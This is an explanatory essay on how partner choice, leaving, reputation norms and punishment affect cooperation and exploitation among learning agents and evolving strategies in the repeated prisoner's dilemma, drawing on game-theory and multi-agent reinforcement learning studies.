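# Partner selection and trust among learning agents: how defectors exploit cooperators who choose their partners

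## The prisoner's dilemma, partner choice and agents that learn

Partner selection is any rule that gives agents some control over whom they deal with, by letting them pick partners or leave them. Biologists and economists study it as an explanation of cooperation, since helping others can benefit even a selfish individual if those who never help end up alone. Computer scientists study it in learning agents, which are programs that start without a strategy and adjust their behavior to the rewards they earn. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) showed that such programs, each maximizing its own reward, learn to cooperate when they can choose their partners. However, agents that cheat may also be able to choose, and they would prefer trusting partners.

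### The game

The usual model of the conflict between private and common interest is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried it out in 1950 on colleagues, who played it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). The story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess at the other's expense, came afterwards from the mathematician Albert Tucker. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. With the payoffs that Anastassacos and colleagues used, a player earns:

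| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 4 | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one point more in both cases, so a player who cares only about its own score will defect whatever it expects the partner to do. Two such players earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

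The order of the payoffs creates the dilemma, but their sizes matter for much of what follows. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player who defects against a cooperator gains one point and the cooperator loses three. If the two players took turns exploiting each other, they would average 2 points a round, which is less than they would get from steady cooperation.

### Playing again with the same partner

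Repeating the game changes the calculation because a partner can respond to earlier moves. Tit-for-Tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last observed move. Suppose each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average. Someone who always cooperates with a Tit-for-Tat player expects 30 points. Someone who always defects expects 13, with 4 from the first round and 1 from each of the nine expected rounds after it. Compared with cooperating, defecting gains one point in the first round and loses two in every later round. Always defecting scores higher only if the chance of another round is below one in three.

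Only the partner's response can deter an agent from defecting. Always-Cooperate, the strategy of cooperating whatever the partner has done, provides no deterrent because a defector earns 4 points against it every time. Always-Defect is the strategy of defecting whatever the partner has done, so cooperating with it doesn't change its behavior.

If everyone gets a new random partner after each round, a defector's victim may still retaliate, but against somebody else. When half the population always cooperates and half always defects, a cooperator averages 1.5 points a round and a defector 2.5, however long play continues.

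Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, made the same comparison with human subjects, using payoffs of 20, 0, 30 and 10 and the same 0.9 chance of another round. Cooperation became the norm in fixed pairs as players gained experience, while defection quickly became the norm under random rematching. When the experimenters moved a cooperating group from fixed pairs to random ones, cooperation broke down at once, and a defecting group recovered just as easily when moved from random pairs to fixed ones. Showing players some of their current partner's history made little difference when matching was still random, which suggests that such information is of limited use to players who cannot refuse a partner.

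Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, proved that cooperation can survive even among strangers who never recognise one another, through contagious punishment. Each victim of a defection starts defecting too, so defection spreads, and the prospect of cooperation collapsing deters players from defecting first. Duffy and Ochs chose their payoffs and group sizes (6 or 14 people) so that such an equilibrium existed in their experiment, but their subjects did not reach it.

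### Picking and leaving

Partner selection offers a way out that asks less of the players. It takes two main forms.

In the first form of partner choice, agents choose from all the others. At the start of each round in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, every agent sees the latest move of every other agent and picks one of those agents as its partner. The chosen agent cannot refuse, and any number of others may choose it in the same round. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) uses the same form and gives each agent one neural network for choosing a partner and another for playing the game.

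The alternative is to let agents leave their partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses populations in which pairs play a round, then stay together or separate according to a rule. Agents who separate get new partners at random. The main example is Out-for-Tat, in which an agent stays with a partner who cooperated and leaves one who defected. In the paper's version, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Opting out in this way is the weakest form of partner selection and the least demanding, because an agent only needs to know what its current partner just did.

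Even this weak power brings cooperators together. If a population is again half cooperators and half defectors, and everyone follows Out-for-Tat and draws any new partner from the whole population, a cooperator has a one in two chance of a cooperative partner in the first round. It keeps a cooperative partner and replaces a defector, so its chance rises to three in four in the second round, seven in eight in the third, and keeps rising. A defector never keeps a partner, so its chance stays at one in two. Defectors lead at first, averaging 2.5 points in every round against a cooperator's 1.5 in the first, but by the sixth round the cooperator's average total is higher (15.05 to 15). Defectors would do worse in a closed population, because cooperators who have found each other stop looking for partners, which leaves a growing share of defectors among those still looking.

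The example depends on the population being mixed. If all agents behave much alike, a new partner is no better than the old one and leaving gains nothing. Russell and colleagues proved a general version of this for agents that learn, showing that Out-for-Tat can raise cooperation if the agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. They also proved that two other rules, always staying and always switching, both end in defection. Fixed pairs did well in the laboratory, but staying fails here because each agent has only a single probability of cooperating. It cannot react to what its partner did, so a lasting partnership does not protect it.

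Picking partners from a list affects earnings more through the number of games each agent plays. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this in 2004 with agents whose strategies never changed but who learned from their earlier earnings whom to approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both cooperators and defectors learned to choose only cooperators. If there are equal numbers of both and each agent makes one choice per round, a cooperator plays three games in an average round: one with the cooperator it chose, one with a cooperator that chose it, and one with a defector that chose it. Under the payoffs used here, it earns 3 + 3 + 0, or 6 points. A defector, whom nobody chooses, plays only the game it starts and earns 4.

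The cooperators come out ahead even though each is exploited in one game out of three, but only because an exploited cooperator scores 0 for that game rather than losing points. If that payoff were −3, each cooperator's total would fall to 3 and the defectors would come out ahead. Partner choice keeps other agents from approaching the defectors, but it also leads every defector to a cooperator.

### Learning from reward

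The agents in most of these experiments do no such arithmetic in advance. Many of them use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every move the agent corrects one estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a point earned next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, just as it would be if there were a 0.9 chance of another round. Anastassacos and colleagues used γ = 0.99, at which a point ten rounds away is still worth about 0.9 of a point now.

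Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 faces a partner who cooperated last time, and its estimates are 22 for defecting and 20 for cooperating. It defects, the partner cooperates, and the agent earns 4, the highest payoff in the game. In the next round, it faces a partner who defected last time, and its best estimate in that situation is only 12. Defecting was therefore worth 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, which is 7.2 less than the agent had expected. The estimate for defecting falls by a tenth of that difference, from 22 to 21.28. After four such experiences, with the other estimates unchanged, it drops below 20 and the agent switches to cooperating. A selfish learner can thus come to cooperate if defecting regularly leads to worse partners, because that lowers its estimate for defecting.

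An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that a different action had become better. Learners therefore make some of their moves at random, and the share of random moves is called the exploration rate. In the 2019 experiment it was 0.05 for moves in the game and 0.1 for the choice of partner. Half the random moves in the game are cooperative, so an agent that had fully settled on cooperating would still defect about once in forty moves. Anyone who judged it only by its last move would sometimes mistake it for a defector. Agents that keep exploring also may not settle on one way of playing, so *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) measures cooperation as an average over time.

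The deeper difficulty is that all the agents learn at once. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a single Q-learner in a stable environment reaches the best policy under modest conditions, but several Q-learners with partly conflicting interests can cycle endlessly without settling on a policy. Each agent's estimates lag behind how the others currently behave. For example, an agent may have learned that partners with a clean record are easy to exploit, while those partners have since been learning to retaliate. Anastassacos and colleagues dealt with this by discarding each agent's stored experience after every episode of play, so that it trained only on recent events. This shortens the lag but cannot remove it, so an agent's estimates will still be out of date when a partner changes suddenly.

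Learners may also fail to cooperate in repeated games where cooperation is possible in theory. In the same study, pairs of Q-learners that played each other repeatedly, with no choice of partner, both learned to defect every time. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) helps explain why this need not always happen. Mutual defection is the only stable outcome for agents that meet only once, whatever their exploration rate. If agents remember the previous round, cooperative strategies can also be stable, but only for some combinations of payoffs, exploration rate and discount factor.

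### Trust and its abuse

Here, an agent trusts its partner when it acts, based on what it knows about that partner, in a way that makes it lose if the partner defects. This definition doesn't involve feelings, so it applies to programs as well as people. An agent that cooperates because its partner cooperated last time is trusting that partner, and if the partner defects, the agent gets 0 when it could have had 1. An Always-Cooperate agent with a randomly assigned partner takes the same risk, but it isn't trusting its partner in this sense because it would have cooperated with anyone. If it chooses its partner based on past behavior, then it is trusting that partner.

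Without trust, agents forgo gains that both sides want. Hammond and colleagues warn of a world where software agents are easy to create and delete but hard to hold to their commitments. They propose giving agents unique identifiers so that reputations can form, as they do in online marketplaces. But people sometimes trust others without good evidence. John Orbell and Robyn Dawes gave experimental subjects the option of not playing the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators did better with that option than without it, and defectors generally did worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the subjects who expected cooperation based that expectation on their own inclination to cooperate, not on any insight into the other player. A cooperator who judges others this way will do well among other cooperators but badly against a player who notices the habit and exploits it.

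Defectors can exploit partner choice in two ways. First, they can select trusting partners, as every defector ends up doing in the Skyrms model. If the chosen agent cannot refuse, its good record attracts exploiters. Second, where agents can leave, a defector can leave before its partner has a chance to respond, so that every game is a first meeting.

The other danger is the feigned cooperator, an agent that cooperates in order to be trusted and intends to defect once that pays more. In the earlier calculation, a selfish agent playing against Tit-for-Tat does better to cooperate until the chance of another round falls below a third or a single round offers far more than usual. An agent that can foresee such a moment has good reason to cooperate until then. Its moves up to that point are the same as a sincere cooperator's, so a partner that has only the record of those moves cannot tell the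 two apart.

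## Selfish learners who pick partners by their last move

In the 2019 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, selfish learners came to cooperate only after a long period in which partner choice mainly helped defectors. The record agents see also has a flaw that later studies have tried to fix.

### Two networks and one visible move

Each agent has a selection network that picks a partner and a playing network that chooses whether to cooperate, with only that partner's last move as input. Picking a partner earns no points in itself, so the selection network learns from the points its choices lead to in the game. Separate networks let the researchers make agents explore more when picking partners than when playing.

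They showed agents only one past move so that the results would be easy to interpret. The playing network can either cooperate or defect with a partner who last cooperated, and can do either with one who last defected, which gives four possible strategies: Always-Cooperate, Always-Defect, Tit-for-Tat, and a reversed Tit-for-Tat that defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. The researchers could then count how many agents followed each strategy at any stage of training.

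The researchers ran the simulation 14 times and compared it with a control that paired agents at random. In the control, agents quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate.

### From exploitation to cooperation

With partner choice, training began the same way. The selection networks could not yet use the records, so cooperating did not attract better partners, and almost all agents became defectors. But a few still cooperated, and the selection networks gradually learned to find them.

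The second phase began at about episode 2,500. Mutual defection fell steeply, and exploitation replaced it. Most agents still defected and had learned only to choose cooperators as partners. A defector earns 4 points against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so better partner choice made defecting more profitable than it had been under random matching. The defectors in the Skyrms model also ended up choosing cooperators, but the agents here could change their own strategies in response.

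At this stage, agents overwhelmingly picked cooperators, but cooperators earned about as much as everyone else. A cooperator gains nothing from being picked by defectors. If ten defectors pick it in one round, it cannot refuse them and earns 0 points from those games, whereas defecting in all ten would have earned it 10. The cooperators that defectors picked most often therefore had the most to gain from learning to retaliate, and the most experience to learn from.

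Defecting against everyone would still have been a mistake, because some agents had learned to pick cooperators and cooperate with them. Defecting against such a visitor would have earned 4 points instead of 3, but it would also have put other visitors off. Tit-for-Tat works well with both kinds of visitor because it copies the visitor's last move.

Exploitation dropped sharply from about episode 5,000, the start of the third phase, as agents learned to retaliate. Mutual cooperation rose steadily from about episode 7,500 and overtook exploitation as the most common outcome at about episode 10,000. By then, 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last game. In the fourth phase, which began after about 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation, and the population earned more than at any earlier time. Tit-for-Tat was at its most common and Always-Defect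 at its rarest.

### Why defectors could not avoid the retaliators

A defector would benefit from picking an Always-Cooperate agent every time. But a Tit-for-Tat agent that has just met a cooperator shows the same last move as an Always-Cooperate agent, so a defector that observes only that move cannot tell them apart.

Suppose a known defector always picks a partner who cooperated last time. It earns 4 points if the partner is an Always-Cooperate agent, but only 1 if the partner is a Tit-for-Tat agent, which sees the defector's last move and defects too. If half of the potential partners play Tit-for-Tat, the defector averages 2.5 points per game, less than the 3 points each agent earns when both cooperate. Defecting earns less than mutual cooperation whenever more than a third of them play Tit-for-Tat. This calculation covers only the games that an agent starts itself. Including the others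 would favor cooperators further, since agents that cooperated last time are chosen more often.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* supports this explanation with a similar experiment, in which 32 agents saw one, five or ten of each other's past moves. With one visible move, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds and then held steady. With five or ten, defectors could tell unconditional cooperators from retaliators, because a retaliator's longer record tends to include some defections. Exploitation surged before it declined, and cooperation took about 100,000 rounds to peak. The final levels of cooperation did not differ significantly.

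This result raises a question about the 2019 experiment, in which exploitation flourished even though agents saw only one move. The original selection network received the last moves of all the other agents as a single list, and the 2026 paper points out that this implicitly identified each agent. The network could learn to favor a particular agent by its place in the list. The later design removed this clue by scoring each candidate separately. The defectors of 2019 may therefore have had more information than a single move when they chose their victims, although the two experiments also differ in their payoffs and in how the selection networks learn.

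### The penalty on punishers

The one-move record shows that an agent defected but not why. Suppose a defector picks agent A, which plays Tit-for-Tat. A defects in return and earns 1 point rather than 0. Everyone now sees a defection as A's last move, so fewer agents pick it in the next round. If A then picks B, another Tit-for-Tat agent whose last move was to cooperate, B defects because of A's record. A cooperates because of B's record, and earns 0 instead of 3. Over the two games, punishing the defector has left A two points worse off. B now has a defection on its record too, although it followed the same rule as A.

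An Always-Cooperate agent in A's place would have given up one point to the defector and kept its clean record. It benefits when others punish defectors but never takes on the burden of punishing them itself, a problem known as second-order free riding. Anastassacos and colleagues found that Always-Cooperate agents earned the most overall for this reason. Inequality was greatest in the third phase, when there were enough Tit-for-Tat agents to hold the defectors back. Defectors then did poorly on average, but some still did well. At episode 7,500 of one simulation, the two highest earners were an Always-Cooperate agent and an Always-Defect agent.

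Most agents thus did not end up with the most profitable strategy, which casts some doubt on how long the arrangement can last. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* proves that Tit-for-Tat is not a stable outcome for two learners in a lasting partnership. When one of them plays it, the other does best to switch to Always-Cooperate if its own discount factor exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner. With the 2019 payoffs, this threshold is again one third, and the agents' discount factor was far above it.

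Agents that choose their partners face the same temptation to stop retaliating, although the proof does not cover partner choice. As defectors become rare, retaliating brings little benefit and can still damage an agent's record. If too many agents stop, defecting becomes worthwhile again. Anastassacos and colleagues report no collapse in cooperation and describe the population as mostly stable after 15,000 episodes. They warn, however, that cooperation depends on enough agents continuing to shut out defectors and sharing the burden of doing so.

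### Too much exploration and too little

The outcome also depended on how often agents made random moves. A population of 20, the size in the researchers' diagrams, makes 40 moves in a round, and on average one agent per round departs from its settled strategy. While every agent defects, the others therefore see about one cooperative move per round that they can learn to respond to. Once every agent cooperates, there is about one unprovoked defection per round, which Tit-for-Tat agents then punish.

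When the researchers raised the exploration rate, the population went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. When they lowered it too far, agents could not adjust their strategies and failed to reach cooperation even with twice as many episodes. Some of the later experiments used a rate that started high and then fell. This is a compromise, but an agent that has nearly stopped exploring may be slow to notice that others have changed.

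### Judging a defection by its target

One way to protect punishers is to take into account whom they defected against. Researchers who study reputation usually give each agent a label, good or bad, and call the rule for updating it a social norm. The one-move record amounts to the simplest norm, image scoring, under which an agent is good if it last cooperated and bad if it last defected. According to *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024), this norm leads to a population that only ever defects, which is why researchers turned to norms that also consider the partner's reputation. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, define two of these alongside image scoring:

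| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Defected against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Defected against a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |

Under simple standing or stern judging, agent A would have kept its good reputation after punishing the defector. Stern judging also deals with second-order free riding, because an Always-Cooperate agent that leaves punishment to others gets a bad reputation as soon as it cooperates with a bad partner.

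Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Q-learners can use such a norm. They matched ten agents at random, with no choice of partner, for 200 encounters per episode. A central authority labelled the agents by stern judging, with one error in a thousand. Each agent saw the labels and learned how to respond to them.

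Most agents learned to ignore the labels and defect. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, agents cooperated barely more often than under a useless norm by which everyone was labeled bad. When the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%. Models in which agents copy successful neighbors had predicted about 70% even at the lower ratio.

The failure has two causes. First, a good reputation is valuable only if others act on it. While everyone defects regardless of labels, an agent that cooperates to earn a good label lowers its own payoff and gets nothing in return. Second, the labels 1 and 0 have no built-in meaning, so a population in which everyone cooperates only with agents labelled 0 can also sustain cooperation. Agents must therefore learn to cooperate and agree on what the labels mean at the same time.

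Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies at the lower benefit-to-cost ratio. First, they added agents with a fixed strategy of cooperating only with partners labelled good. When these made up 20% of the population, the others reliably learned to cooperate and mostly adopted the same strategy. Second, they rewarded each agent partly for how well it would do against a copy of itself. This favors cooperative strategies, because a defector earns nothing against its copy. Cooperation rose to 75% at most, because some agents learned to cooperate with those labelled good and others with those labelled bad. With both remedies together, fixing the strategy of 5% of the agents was enough to get at least 90% cooperation.

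The task became much harder when the agents also had to assign the labels. A randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter and received no reward for judging well. Even with both remedies and half of the population fixed, cooperation reached only 80%. About three quarters of the time, the agents settled on image scoring, the norm that penalizes punishers.

Half the agents there had to punish even if it hurt their reputations, which may explain why image scoring worked at all. Similarly, in the model in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, cooperation under image scoring is stable if agents care enough about the future and see each other's reputations often enough, but the model assumes that agents always defect against bad partners. Image scoring therefore seems to fail only when punishing is optional. Smit and Santos analysed agents that could choose any strategy, in a population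 split into two groups, and cooperation broke down completely when image scoring applied to interactions within each group.

Later experiments with stern judging have been more encouraging than the one in 2021. In simulations by Smit and Santos, 50 Q-learners cooperated almost as much as theory predicts when the benefit was ten times the cost. At lower ratios, success depended heavily on how many agents started with estimates that favored cooperating with good partners. Only one agent in each pair decided whether to help, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

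*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* covers eight norms, known as the leading eight, which all treat cooperating with a good partner as good and defecting against a bad one as justified. If reputations are almost always visible, cooperation is stable under all eight whenever the discount factor exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. In simulations, agents that began as defectors learned the cooperative strategy for each norm. The 2021 agents' discount factor was well above this ratio, so cooperation was probably stable for them too, but they had trouble reaching it.

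None of these three studies let agents choose their partners. They show that a better norm can protect punishers, but not what happens when defectors can use good reputations to find victims.

### Punishing without defecting

Another remedy is to separate punishment from the game. A Tit-for-Tat agent can punish only by defecting, which hurts its record. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, gave agents a third network for deciding whether to punish another agent after each round, so an agent could cooperate in every game and still penalize defectors.

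In their experiment, each of five agents picked a partner for ten rounds at a time, and the chosen agent again could not refuse. All the agents could see each other's reputations, which were running totals over each agent's lifetime. Cooperating added one point and defecting took one away. Punishing a defector added two points, and punishing a cooperator took away three. Punishing defectors therefore improved an agent's reputation, the opposite of what happened in 2019.

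Punishing took 10 points of reward from the punisher and 3 from the target. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back and so lost 3 overall. Agents stopped punishing and every population ended in defection, with or without partner choice, although the researchers had hoped that the gain in reputation would make up for the loss by attracting better partners. In the other version, the punisher got 12 points back and so gained 2 overall, and every population learned to cooperate.

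Learners therefore punished when doing so earned them points immediately, but not when the reward was a better reputation. The 2019 results fit this pattern, since agents learned to defect against defectors for an immediate extra point, despite the harm to their records. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the punisher's reward in the 2025 experiment to letting a punisher take an offender's property, but the offender loses only 3 points and the punisher receives 12, so most of those points must come from elsewhere.

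Even with this subsidy, cooperation developed slowly when agents could punish only their own partners. At first they often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. They began to punish mainly defectors after about episode 140, and cooperation began to rise quickly around episode 350. As defectors became rarer, so did punishment, which eased the pressure on the remaining defectors. In the preprint of the same study, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) put the remaining share of defectors at about 10%. Populations of up to 30 agents behaved much like the groups of five.

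Cooperation was higher when uninvolved agents punished, and highest when both they and the partners could. But these populations never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, which lowered their total reward. Total reward was highest in populations where agents chose their partners and punished only those partners.

Partner choice had a secondary effect on cooperation. Agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time, whichever form of punishment was available. When agents punished only their own partners, partner choice raised cooperation somewhat and dampened the cycles of defection and punishment. When uninvolved agents punished, partner choice slightly slowed the growth of cooperation.

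Agents used reputations well when picking partners, but defection spread when they could also see reputations while deciding whether to punish. They did better when they based punishment only on the moves just played.

Dasgupta and Musolesi also point out a weakness of the 2019 record that is unrelated to punishers. If only the last move counts, a defector can cooperate once to look trustworthy and then exploit the next partner. With their running total, a good reputation takes longer to earn, but a defector can still use the same trick over a longer period. An agent with 100 more cooperations than defections can defect 50 times in a row and still have a better reputation than a newcomer that has never defected.

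## Why defectors gain from leaving, and what stops them

Where nobody keeps records, a defector can cheat one partner, leave, and start again with another. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) gives the examples of a worker who shirks, quits and finds another employer, and a borrower who defaults and finds a new lender in another city. In the paper's model, two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly until one of them leaves or dies. Players without a partner meet at random and learn nothing about each other's past.

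*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this model and simulates how strategies spread in it. Each agent follows a fixed strategy instead of learning from its own rewards, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. These strategies can still respond to what a partner does, so a victim can retaliate or leave, and an agent can hold back from trusting a newcomer.

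### The hit-and-run defector

In the simplified model, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner b points. Two cooperators earn b − 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns b and the cooperator loses 1. Setting b = 3 and adding one point to every payoff gives the 3, 0, 4 and 1 used earlier. The added point doesn't change which strategy does better.

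Under the earlier payoffs, a cooperator earns 30 points over ten rounds with one Tit-for-Tat partner, and a defector earns 13. A defector who can leave earns 40 over ten rounds by taking 4 points from a new partner each round and leaving before that partner can retaliate.

Retaliation within the partnership cannot deter this hit-and-run defector, because it has already left. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara proved that a population cannot be in equilibrium if everyone cooperates in the first round of every partnership. A hit-and-run defector would earn the highest payoff in the game from each partnership, while the others could average no more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. This is true no matter how valuable cooperation is or how long partnerships last. Ellison's contagious punishment cannot deter the defector either, because the population in the model is so large that the defector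 is never affected by its victims' retaliation against others.

Out-for-Tat held defectors back in the earlier example only because half of the defectors' new partners were also defectors. Where nearly everyone cooperates, a defector is no worse off when a partner leaves, since the next one will be just as trusting.

### How long newcomers must wait

One remedy is to make a new partnership worth less than an old one. For example, everyone could defect for the first T rounds with a new partner, then cooperate, and leave any partner who departs from this pattern. The opening rounds are called the trust-building phase. Graser and colleagues explain that the players build trust by staying together despite the defections.

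The phase must be long enough to make hit-and-run defection unprofitable. Let d be the probability that a pair survives each round, meaning that nothing outside the partnership breaks it up. In a settled population, the share of players who are past the opening phase is d^T. They earn b − 1 each and the rest earn nothing, so the average payoff per round is:

d^T × (b − 1)

A patient hit-and-run defector would wait out the opening phase, defect in round T + 1, and leave. It has a d^T chance of getting that far with any given partner, so it expects d^T × b points from each partnership. The partnership lasts 1 + d + … + d^T rounds on average, which equals (1 − d^(T+1)) / (1 − d). Dividing the points by the rounds gives the defector's average payoff per round:

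d^T × b × (1 − d) / (1 − d^(T+1))

The others are safe if their average is at least as high. Since d^T appears on both sides, it cancels, leaving:

(b − 1)(1 − d^(T+1)) ≥ b(1 − d)

With no opening phase, T is 0 and the condition becomes b − 1 ≥ b, which is never true, so the earlier impossibility result follows.

Take b = 2 and d = 0.8, so that partnerships last five rounds on average if nobody leaves. With one opening round, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.40, so defectors can still invade. With two, the left side rises to 0.488 and the population is safe. The average payoffs per round are:

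| Opening rounds of defection | Player who then cooperates | Player who then defects and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) prove the same condition in the appendix to the working-paper version of *Repeated games with partner choice*. They write it as b ≥ (1 − d^(T+1)) / (d − d^(T+1)), which for d = 0.8 requires a benefit of at least 2.25 with one opening round and about 1.69 with two. They also check the other deviations. Leaving during the opening phase earns nothing, and cooperating during it earns a negative payoff. Defecting later than round T + 1 leads to the same condition, so a defector gains nothing by cooperating for a while first. If the condition fails for some T, every equilibrium must open with more than T rounds of defection.

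For a single opening round, the condition simplifies to b ≥ 1 + 1/d. The right side is always above 2, so one round is never enough when b = 2, even if partnerships last almost forever. No opening phase is long enough unless b is greater than 1/d. Fixed pairs need almost the same minimum benefit to sustain cooperation, so the freedom to leave delays cooperation but hardly narrows the conditions that allow it.

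With b = 2 and d = 0.8, a population that waits for the shortest safe phase before cooperating earns 36% less than it would by always cooperating. Populations may also wait longer than they need to. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies agents that follow a fixed sequence of moves and restart it whenever their move differs from their partner's. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and very patient agents, a stable cooperative sequence needs at least two opening defections, but more starting populations end up at sequences with longer openings than at the most profitable sequence. Learning agents can also discover an opening phase for themselves, as in *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026).

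Players lose some payoff in the opening phase with each new partner, and this deters defectors only because they change partners more often. Players who lose a good partner through no fault of their own also take this loss again. The phase does not reveal who the defectors are, because a patient hit-and-run defector behaves just like everyone else until it defects.

### Other reasons to keep a partner

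However, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found equilibria in which some players cooperate immediately and others only after an opening phase. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 55 points, exploiting a cooperator gives 60, mutual defection gives nothing, and an exploited cooperator loses 1. About 88% of the players looking for a partner cooperate immediately, and the rest defect for one round first. Players of the same kind stay together, but when players of different kinds meet, the one who defects first exploits the other and they separate.

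Both kinds average about 54 points a round, compared with just under 50 if everyone waited. The exploiters make a cooperative partner worth keeping, because anyone who leaves a cooperative partner may meet an exploiter next. A pure hit-and-run defector would do slightly worse than either kind, since it would earn 60 points from most new partners but nothing from the rest. A minority of exploiters can make it safe for the majority to trust strangers, though they lose a point each time they meet an exploiter.

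Hit-and-run defection is also discouraged when new partners are hard to find. The impossibility result assumes that anyone who leaves gets a new partner right away. If leaving carries a high enough risk of spending time alone, everyone can cooperate from the first round. Economists use the same reasoning to explain how the threat of unemployment discourages workers from shirking.

### Why the option to leave still raises cooperation

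So far, the freedom to leave seems to hinder cooperation. To measure its overall effect, Graser and colleagues ran two sets of simulations with 100 agents each, and let agents leave their partners in only one set. Random mutations produced new strategies of almost any kind. The researchers varied b from 1 to 6 and d from 0.01 to 0.95.

Averaged over this range, cooperation was 42% higher when agents could leave, and it was never lower than without leaving for any combination of b and d. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact figure, because it depends on their choice to stop at b = 6. Stopping at 5 would have made the difference larger, and stopping at 7 somewhat smaller. Even at the most favorable combination, cooperation averaged only 78.5%.

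One reason for the increase is that leaving brings similar agents together. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that both defect for one round with a new partner and then cooperate. They differ only in how they respond to a later defection: one, the leaver, finds a new partner, while the other, the grudger, stays and defects for as long as the partnership lasts.

A lone defector does worse among grudgers than among leavers. With b = 3 and d = 0.8, an Always-Defect agent among grudgers averages 0.48 points a round, because after one successful defection it is stuck with a partner who retaliates. Among leavers it averages 1.33, because each victim leaves and it can find another. Both averages are below the 1.6 points that cooperators earn among themselves.

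The advantage shifts as defectors become more common. In a population split evenly between leavers and defectors, leavers spend about 74% of their rounds with other leavers, because those partnerships last. If grudgers replaced the leavers, they would spend only 50% of their rounds with each other. According to the working paper's formulas, leavers earn more than defectors once leavers make up about 5% of the population, while grudgers need to make up 12.5%.

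Leavers also do better than grudgers when the two compete directly. After being exploited, a grudger earns nothing until the partnership ends, while a leaver may find a cooperator but risks losing another point to a defector. With these payoffs, staying is better only if more than about 91% of the agents looking for partners are defectors, and at that point defectors already earn more than both strategies. Graser and colleagues proved that leavers do better than grudgers wherever cooperation is increasing, for any values of b and d.

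### How peaceful populations lose their defenses

Neither kind of punishment lasts forever. Suppose everyone plays Tit-for-Tat in fixed pairs. A mutant that always cooperates would earn exactly as much as the others, since nobody defects and there is nothing to retaliate against, so selection doesn't remove it. In a population of 100, the mutant has a one in a hundred chance of eventually taking over by luck. If it does, Always-Defect can invade because nobody punishes defection anymore.

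In this two-step process, called an indirect invasion, the first mutant does no harm itself but removes the defense against the second. Leavers can be invaded the same way. A mutant that defects for one round and then cooperates with any partner, without ever leaving, does as well among leavers as they do. If it takes over, an Always-Defect agent can exploit the same partner round after round.

In the 2019 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents had a reason to stop retaliating because it damaged their records. The ability to retaliate can also disappear by chance when it goes unused. Graser and colleagues proved that no equilibrium with a finite number of strategies is safe from indirect invasion, whether or not agents can leave. In their simulations, cooperation repeatedly arose and collapsed, and its average level depended largely on how long each phase lasted.

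Leaving can prolong the cooperative phase. If mutations are so rare that each mutant dies out or takes over before the next appears, leavers and grudgers are equally vulnerable. With more frequent mutations, defectors often arrive while some agents can still punish them. Leavers then tend to find each other and recover, and selection removes more of the agents that can no longer punish. In a smaller model with 40 agents and four strategies, more frequent mutations increased the time the population spent with leavers relative to grudgers, until mutations were so frequent that selection had little effect.

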